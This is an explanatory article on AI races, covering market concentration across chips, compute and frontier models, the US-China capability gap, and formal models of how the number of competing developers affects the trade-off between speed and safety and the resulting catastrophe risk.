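# Market Concentration, Fragmentation and National Industrial Policy in AI Races

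## What an AI race is and how the industry is structured

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain from reaching a level of AI capability before their rivals. Most developers are companies. Frontier developers are those that train models at or near the highest current capability, and the best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Getting there first can bring a company customers, investors and staff, and governments hope it will bring them economic and military advantage. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, once President Trump's AI czar, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

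Part of the gain from arriving earlier is a contest effect, in which the winner takes a prize from a rival without making the prize any larger. Suppose a company releases a coding model in March instead of June, and so wins a contract that a competitor would have had. The company gains the whole contract, while its customer gains three months' use of the model. Releasing early therefore benefits the company more than it benefits the world.

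This would be ordinary in business without the speed-safety trade-off. A developer that spends money, computing power and time on moving faster has less of each for making its system safe. Two more months of testing shorten its lead by two months, and chips running safety experiments cannot train the next model. The trade-off is only partial, because some safety work also improves the product (customers like a model that reliably follows instructions), and a company will fund that work anyway. The worry is about safety work that does not improve the product. Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of competition among AI developers, that rivalry may push companies to skimp on safety research to get ahead, though they do not measure the effect. A catastrophe would also mostly harm people outside the company that caused it. The hazard externality is the part of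 the added risk that a developer imposes on others and leaves out of its own decisions.

The chance that at least one AI developer causes a catastrophe depends on how many developers there are and how risky each one is. If each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the accidents are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 2%, the risk is 2% with one developer and 9.6% with five, so more developers can mean more risk even if no company becomes more careless. But five developers at 1% each bring a risk of 4.9%, slightly less than one developer at 5%. The effect of adding developers therefore depends on how *p* changes with the number of rivals, which researchers study with formal race models. If all five developers share the same flawed training method, their accidents are not independent and will tend to happen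 together. The chance of at least one is then lower than the formula gives, but the accident is bigger if it happens.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, or of an input to it. Fragmentation is the opposite case, in which development is spread over many independent firms. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index: square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. For four firms with a quarter of the market each, the sum is

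4 × 25² = 2,500.

If one of the four has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is

70² + 3 × 10² = 4,900 + 300 = 5,200.

Both markets have four firms, but squaring the shares gives the large firm far more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is 4 for the even market and about 1.9 for the lopsided one. The index does not measure how close the firms are in capability. A market in which two firms each have half the revenue scores 5,000 whether they are equally capable or one is two years ahead, and in a race that difference can matter more than the shares.

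The score also depends on which layer of the industry is measured. For chips, the bottom layer, Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate that in February 2024 Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-center GPUs, the processors on which most developers train their models. That share alone gives an index above 9,600. Several other steps in the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to fabrication, also have near-monopolists. The 98% excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use, which have become a serious alternative. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI.

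The next layer up consists of the companies that own the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An outsider would need a very large amount of capital to join them. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, put the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect for 2026 at about $700 billion.

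The next layer is frontier models, which a handful of developers build. Above them is the application layer, where companies build products on other people's models. This layer is much more open to new companies. Mint's *Meta's Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 AI startups and describes corporate spending on AI software as spread across a varied mix of tools. That openness may not last. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs end up building the applications depends on who controls the infrastructure underneath.

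### Why the model layer tends to concentrate

In Korinek and Vipra's account, training costs are the most basic force behind market concentration. A developer pays a huge fixed cost to train a model and a small cost each time someone uses it, so the firm with the most users has the lowest cost per user. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, which spreads the fixed cost over many markets. The fixed cost also keeps rising. Spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for the 15 years before they wrote.

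Suppose the whole AI market yields $12 billion a year before training costs, and each firm must spend $2 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Six firms can survive. If the yield doubles each year while the cost triples, only four can survive after one year ($24 billion against $6 billion) and two after the next ($48 billion against $18 billion). If the yield grows faster than the cost, more firms can survive. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster. Costs have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

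Data feedback is a weaker force. Users generate data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra concede that user data are not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this feedback can even favor a company that is behind if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. Habit probably protects a leader more, since people who have settled on one assistant seldom switch.

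AI development also has a feedback loop that older digital platforms never had. AI models now do much of the programming that goes into building AI models, so a developer with a better internal model makes faster progress on the next one. As long as further progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader's advantage compounds, and in the extreme case no other company ever catches up. This was mostly speculation in 2024 but is less so now. Epoch AI estimated that by October 2026 the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. However, heavy use does not prove that a lead is widening, and every leading developer can use its own models in the same way.

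Vertical integration, the joining of firms at different layers, lets a firm use its power in one market to gain power in another. Google designs chips, owns data centers, trains models and builds them into its search engine and office software. A company that controls an input can withhold it from rivals or charge them more, and one that controls distribution can favor its own model. Korinek and Vipra also see a benefit, since a merged firm does not add a profit margin at every step and may therefore charge less.

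The study's own history is the best evidence for doubting how much these forces explain. The first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an early version, warned of a future in which one or two providers controlled a significant portion of the economy. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, xAI had gone from its founding to the top three in 17 months, and prices barely covered running costs. The study still warned of concentration. Many digital platform markets also began with years of fierce, loss-making competition before a shake-out left one or a few survivors. Fierce competition today is therefore consistent with either lasting competition or eventual concentration.

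### The field in late 2026

Five American developers use most of the computing power at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
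| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Among these five alone, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 2,200, a little below the 2,500 for four equal firms. This figure makes the firms look more independent than they are, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. SpaceX also now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

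American models are also clearly more capable than Chinese ones. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that lag, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The same article estimates that the top American developers have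 roughly 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary widely. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Axios reported this under the title *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then assessed the model's hacking skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the frontier. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap might widen to nine months. The estimates vary partly because the gap itself changes and partly because they rely on different tests. For safety purposes, the hacking results deserve more weight than the coding results.

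Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and they have users in the United States too. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index. In hacking skills, the lag was six to seven months by October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The *n* in the formula for catastrophe therefore depends on which capability one considers. Only a few companies can build a system at today's frontier, but half a year later several more can match it, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Revenue is much more concentrated than capability. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

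### Whether a bust would enlarge the biggest firms

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 as investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off soon enough. Anthropic went public during the decline, on November 19. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $93.5 billion, that its shares had fallen most of the way back to their offer price a day later, and that many other AI companies had postponed their listings until 2027.

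Several writers expect a crash to concentrate the industry. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the danger to the railroad busts and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Unprofitable young companies need new investors every year or two, and investors stay away in a bust. The technology giants can wait because they have profits from other businesses, an advantage that AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* emphasizes. Mint expects the giants to pick up staff and technology cheaply in a crash, often through deals that avoid merger review because the buyer formally only hires people and licenses software. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection for $650 million in 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI for $2.7 billion. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*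 suggests that open-weight models could counter this concentration, since they would survive a crash and newcomers could build on them.

The argument is more convincing for small companies than for the leaders. Neither Inflection nor Character.AI was a leading frontier developer when it made its deal, and Anthropic raised its record sum in a falling market. But technology giants bought a further $26 billion of its shares at the offer price, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026), so its independence is limited. The giants are also exposed. West cites Morgan Stanley analysts' projection that they will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. A bust would probably reduce the number of startups and second-rank developers first, but it is much harder to say whether there would also be fewer companies at the frontier.

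### Three claims about structure and danger

People who worry about AI races make three claims about the structure of the field. The first is that a few dominant firms have weak incentives to be safe and create single points of failure and attack, whose breakdown or capture disables everything that depends on them. The second is that many firms race harder than a few and are difficult to regulate. The third is that countries race harder when governments subsidise their own AI companies or keep out foreign chips and models.

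The claims about dominant firms and about many firms have opposite policy implications. If both are true, breaking up a dominant firm reduces one danger but increases another, and so does letting rivals merge. The choice then depends on how large each effect is and at which layer of the industry it operates. National policy complicates the choice further, because a government that supports a domestic champion can concentrate its home market while adding another competitor to the international race.

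## How the number of rivals changes the choice between speed and safety

The claim that many firms race harder than a few comes mostly from formal models. Researchers specify what developers want and what they can choose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. These models can show what has to be true for an extra rival to make everyone less careful, but they cannot measure how dangerous AI is.

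### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

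The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, a team with no skill and no precautions ties with a fully careful team of maximum skill. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for a skill gap of only a tenth of the full range.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

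Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the gain is *es* × ε/μ. The cost is the extra risk ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

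*s* = μ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. The number of teams matters here because of the cost. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it will rarely suffer from its own carelessness. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five choose 20%. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the runner-up gains by undercutting it. More teams raise the danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. With *n* teams, the average gap between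 the best two is μ/(*n* + 1), which halves when the number of teams goes from two to five.

The third case is the exception. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take large risks and strong ones take small risks or none. More teams make a team of any given strength less careful, but they also make it less likely that the winner is weak. When skill matters enough, the second effect is larger. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

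| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams does not always increase the danger. When skill largely determines who wins and each team knows only its own skill, five teams are safer than two. When skill matters enough and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, every team is fully careful and an extra team changes nothing. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not learn each other's skill.

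The current industry looks different from those situations. Developers publish benchmark results and independent testers rank their models, so the field most closely resembles the case in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities. It doesn't match that case perfectly, because companies hold some models back for a while, but the exception is still a weak argument for fragmentation.

When capabilities are public, the number of teams is also only a rough guide to the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 takes every precaution whether it has one rival or ten, while a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 20%. A merger between the second and third teams could therefore increase the danger if it let them catch up with the leader.

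### Rivals with a stake in each other's success

Enmity depends partly on how much the losers get. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the same model a windfall clause, a promise by each developer to give a share τ of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. Firms value donated profits less than profits they keep. The authors measure this with a "donation enmity" *d*, which is 0 if a donation is as good to the firm as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The winner and the losers all get the same benefit from the donated part, so they compete only for the rest. Enmity falls from *e* to

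*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*),

and the leader's safety rises accordingly.

In a race between two firms with μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, where both know each other's capabilities once the race begins, the risk of disaster is 23% without a clause. If both pledge half the prize, their enmity falls to about 0.31 and the risk to 15%. If both pledge all of it, they have nothing left to race for and the risk is zero. The full pledge is also better for the firms, because the safety gained is worth more than the profits given up. Each expects a payoff of 0.60, compared with 0.58 without a clause and slightly less than 0.58 with the half pledge.

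Firms are more willing to join the pledge when they have more rivals. With two firms, a firm benefits from the full pledge at any donation enmity up to about 0.42. With five, the limit is about 0.67, so a firm would sign even if it preferred a rival's victory to the chosen causes. With that many rivals, the race without a clause is so dangerous that almost any way out is attractive.

Getting a promise that holds is difficult. In Bova and colleagues' version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Shareholdings would work the same way but rely less on promises. A technology giant that owns part of a rival developer, as several do, loses less when that rival wins, though the stake would have to be large compared with the prize to make much difference.

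### A fixed pool of resources

In the models so far, an extra team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead studies what happens when more firms divide the same resources. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

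As the number of firms grows, each uses a larger share of its chips for speed. Suppose two firms have 50 chips each and use 40% of them for speed. Across the industry, 40 chips go to speed and 60 to safety. If instead five firms have 20 chips each and use 60% of them for speed, 60 chips go to speed and 40 to safety. The industry still has 100 chips, but AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

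The paper also finds a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that size, they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose the prize is worth 60 to the winner, and every firm, including any that stayed out, loses 50 in a catastrophe. With two equal firms and a 20% risk, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 14. With five equal firms and a 32% risk, each expects 0.2 × 0.68 × 60 − 0.32 × 50, or about −8. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that withdraws while the other four continue at a 30% risk expects −15, so each firm loses less by staying in the race.

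*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using real options theory, which deals with when to make an irreversible investment. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy a dangerous technology early even though its expected value is negative. The prospect of a larger shared disaster does not by itself make them more careful. The gap between what they do and what would be best for everyone widens as the potential disaster becomes more severe, and narrows only as safety research nears completion.

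In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Restricting access to chips could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

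### Gan's hurdle for slowing down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race quantitatively and separates the forces behind it. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, so developers choose only how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

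Speed still reduces safety, because safety knowledge takes time to build up and a faster developer reaches the dangerous levels of capability with less of it. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower also adds risk, because the world spends more months exposed to each level. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). If that probability is 75%, a *V* of 8.3% a month means that one more month of delay lowers it by about two percentage points.

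The model's results depend on developers learning from safety research. If they learned nothing from it, delay would only add exposure, and neither a racing developer nor a regulator would have a reason to slow down.

If no catastrophe happens, each developer keeps a business worth *B* and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of the prize against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Developers also discount the future at a rate *r* per month. Consider one developer that is level with its rivals and could finish a month earlier:

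1. **The cost.** It runs one of *N* projects, each of which carries one *N*th of the hazard, so cumulative hazard rises by *V*/*N*.
2. **The gain from discounting.** It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth *r*.
3. **The gain from the contest.** Its chance of the prize is 1/*N* and rises by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by Π and dividing by its expected payoff, *B* + Π/*N*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn.

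In equilibrium the cost equals the two gains together. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least that much hazard.

If a common rule that binds every developer sets the pace, they all finish a month earlier or later together. Nobody's odds of the prize change, and the full hazard *V* counts against a gain of *r*, so the hurdle is just *r*. The racing hurdle therefore consists of *r* for discounting, (*N* − 1)*r* for the hazard externality, and κ(*N* − 1)π for the contest effect. The hazard externality arises because a catastrophe destroys the stakes of all *N* developers, but each considers only its own.

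Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at 3*B*. At that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The results are as follows, with the hurdle and its parts in percent a month:

| | Common rule | Two developers | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contest effect | 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
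| **Hurdle** | **0.25** | **5.0** | **8.3** | **10.6** |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 0.06% | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of takeoff (months) | 69 | 27.7 | 18 | 14.6 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 6% | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Adding a third developer has a large effect on the choice between speed and safety, adding a fourth has a smaller one, and adding a fifth has none. The fourth's effect is smaller partly because four developers already spend the maximum of 95% on research and the other 5% on safety.

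These scenarios are illustrative, and their probabilities are not estimates of the real risk. The three developers, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% on research, then chooses κ so that three developers do so. The column for three developers is therefore mostly an input, and the model's contribution is the comparison with the other columns.

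### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The share of the risk due to the contest depends on which force is removed first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, three developers use 0.33% of their computing power on research, and the risk falls from 75% to 12%. A common rule lowers it to 6%. When the contest is removed first, it therefore accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91%.

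If the hazard externality is removed first, each developer considers the full hazard of its own research but still competes for the prize. The hurdle falls to 2.75% a month, research to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. In this order, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that considers only a third of the hazard reacts to every gain from speed, including the gain in the contest, as if it were three times as large.

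The contest's share is large partly because of the method. At 50% research, the value of a month is 8.3%, while discounting and the hazard externality together account for a hurdle of only 0.75%. Because Gan chooses κ to make the developers race at that speed, the contest has to account for the rest. The calculation shows that something besides impatience and the hazard externality must drive a race that fast, but it does not independently establish that the prize does.

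A lower level of danger changes the balance. Gan also fits the model to a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle (% a month) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if one removes the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| The same, if one removes the hazard externality first | 39% | 20% |
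| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

In the safer scenario, the hazard externality explains more than the contest does on average. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past 50% research, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. The surveys did not ask specifically about a rapid takeoff, which Gan expects to be riskier. Still, a risk near the survey figures would be a reason for caution about the claim that the prize is the main problem.

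The size of the prize matters in any case. In Gan's model, cutting the prize's share of industry earnings from 50% to 25%, with κ unchanged, lowers research from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. This result, from a quite different model, supports the argument for the windfall clause. A loser in Gan's baseline gets a quarter of what the winner gets, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

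### What one developer's restraint achieves

If one of three developers slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. With the milder restraint of cutting its research to 10%, a single developer achieves 30% of the reduction that a common rule at 10% would bring.

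Rivals may not slow down when one developer does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to if the commitment is credible, according to a Harris School of Public Policy article, but in Gan's model the response depends on the number of rivals. When one developer slows, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But a better chance of winning can also make a further month's lead more valuable. If one of *N* evenly matched developers slows slightly, the fear of catastrophe outweighs the value of a longer lead only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where Π is the prize. That threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. With a prize of 3*B*, a single rival slows down, two rivals do not react, and three rivals have a reason to speed up. A small slowdown is therefore most likely to be matched when there are only two developers.

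A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to the common-rule pace would also fail in this model, because each would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 lets each company set its own speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it. In other models, firms restrain each other without outside enforcement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two firms that watch each other's progress can keep development close to what safety research can handle.

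Complete openness works better in theory. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier and nobody can get ahead, which removes the contest. Each developer's research also moves everyone's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion, which removes the hazard externality. The hurdle falls to *r*, and the developers voluntarily slow to the common-rule pace.

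Real openness is a long way from publishing every finding on the day someone makes it. Releasing the parameters of a finished model is a much weaker step. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again, and their published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. At Gan's κ, a developer that publishes four months late still has a head start that multiplies its odds by about 1.35. The catastrophe in the model is a failure or loss of control at the developers' own frontier, so the model excludes harm by people who download an open-weight model.

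### Whether entrants bring new resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a fixed supply of chips is split among more firms as rivals are added, whereas in Gan's model each developer keeps its own computing power, so adding one increases the industry's total.

Breaking up an existing company creates two rivals but gives them no new resources. If the industry is below the critical size, the breakup does damage in two ways, because the firms face more competition and each has less to spend on safety.

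An entrant with its own investors looks more like Gan's case, but only over the long run. Factories can produce only so many AI chips in a year, so much of what a newcomer buys or rents would otherwise have gone to an existing developer. Within a year or two, entry probably divides a nearly fixed supply of chips. Over a longer period, it can draw more money into chip production and increase the supply. The incentive to race rises in both cases, so the prediction that more developers means more speed applies to both. The effect on safety spending is less certain because it depends on how much each firm has and how close the industry is to the critical size.

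### Whether each frontier adds its own hazard

Gan's table for two, three and four developers assumes that each of the *N* developers carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so four would be no more dangerous than two if all kept to the same pace. This assumption isolates the effect on incentives, but it also contributes to that effect, because each of four developers is responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and so has less reason to slow down.

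Gan also tries the alternative, in which each project carries a fixed hazard regardless of how many others there are. The hurdle is then about 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It peaks at three because each additional rival also reduces everyone's chance of winning. Beyond three, adding developers can make each one race less hard. Total risk still rises from one developer to five in Gan's calculations, because more projects can go wrong. Gan presents this as a numerical finding for these cases and does not claim that it always holds.

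More rivals can mean more danger for two reasons, which call for different remedies. If developers race harder, a limit on speed addresses the problem. If the number of dangerous projects grows, a speed limit solves only part of the problem, and safety also depends on how well regulators can oversee every project.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide when to stop development for good, and assume that only the most advanced system is dangerous. A firm that is behind therefore adds nothing to the hazard itself, although it may push the leader to go further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival would stay where it is. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for this limit extends to more than two firms.

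The ceiling depends on how much a firm gains by advancing when it is level with its rivals. If firms divide a fixed prize according to Gan's contest formula, that gain is κ(1 − 1/*N*), which is half of κ with two firms, two-thirds with three and four-fifths with five. Each additional rival raises the ceiling by less than the one before. This result depends on good information. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium even with two firms.

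Which developers create the risk probably depends on the type of accident. If the danger comes from a capability nobody has had before, the leader creates most of it, and a follower that arrives half a year later can benefit from what others have learned. If the danger comes from careless handling of a capability already known to be dangerous, every developer that reaches it adds to the risk, and a hurried follower may add more than the leader.

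### Who bears the loss

All these models assume that a catastrophe wipes out the developers' own payoffs, which gives them some reason to be careful. The hazard externality therefore includes only the risk they impose on each other. Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' joint payoff, so it leaves out both the public's losses and what customers would gain from earlier progress. The best pace for the industry may therefore differ from the best pace for the public. A developer without rivals would have no contest to win and no competitors to put at risk, but it would still ignore the public's losses.

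Competition can improve safety when the potential harms are less extreme. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to other firms, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. More competition among them generally increases that investment. However, the paper's main model has only one provider, so the result concerns competition in the application layer and offers little evidence about a race between frontier developers. The result also requires that the customers bear the cost of the harm. A company will notice and complain if its assistant gives clients wrong answers, but a catastrophe that mostly harms strangers does not reduce what the company will pay for the model.

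*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

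## Whether a dominant firm has less reason to be careful

A developer without close rivals has less reason to hurry, since adding rivals usually intensifies a race. It may still be careless, because its customers have nowhere else to go and it may expect the government to pay for its mistakes. But it also has more to lose from an accident and more time to prevent one.

### What customers can make a firm do

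A company has a commercial reason to make its product safe if customers would otherwise leave. Suppose a testing program costs $30 million a year. The company keeps the program if dropping it would drive away customers who bring in $50 million of profit a year. But if switching is so troublesome that the company would lose only $10 million of that profit, it makes more money by dropping the program.

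Switching from one AI assistant to another may become very hard. Choi and colleagues point out that a personal agent learns its user's preferences and habits, so anyone who changes provider has to train a new agent and rebuild the software around it. The effect on safety changes over time. While customers are still choosing a provider, the difficulty of switching makes it more valuable to arrive first, which intensifies the race. Once they have settled, the provider can keep most of them even if it neglects safety, but also if it delays a release by a few months.

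Even customers who are free to leave may have little influence. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced this to the limited information that prices carry. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price has to keep it low enough for its marginal customer, the one who is only just willing to buy. If it improves the product, it can raise the price by what the improvement is worth to that customer, regardless of what it is worth to everyone else.

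At a given level of output, a monopolist supplies too little quality exactly when the average customer values an improvement more than the marginal customer does, and too much when the average customer values it less (Lambertini 1998, *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?*). Suppose an extra round of safety testing costs $10 per customer, and the average customer values it at $20 but the marginal customer at only $5. The monopolist can add only $5 to its price, so it skips the testing, although its customers would gain twice what the testing costs. If the marginal customer values the testing at $25 and the average customer at $8, the monopolist does the testing even though it costs more than its customers gain.

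Monopolists also sell less than they could, which can offset the problem. Lambertini shows that if customers' tastes are evenly spread and a monopolist prices some customers out, it offers the same quality as an ideal planner would, but to half as many people. If it serves the whole market, quality is too low, especially in the cheapest versions, because making those worse pushes richer customers towards expensive ones.

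How much an AI developer gains from extra testing therefore depends on who its marginal customer is. A casual user would never notice the testing, but if the customer is a hospital or bank that has held back because it distrusts the technology, even a monopolist has a strong reason to reassure it.

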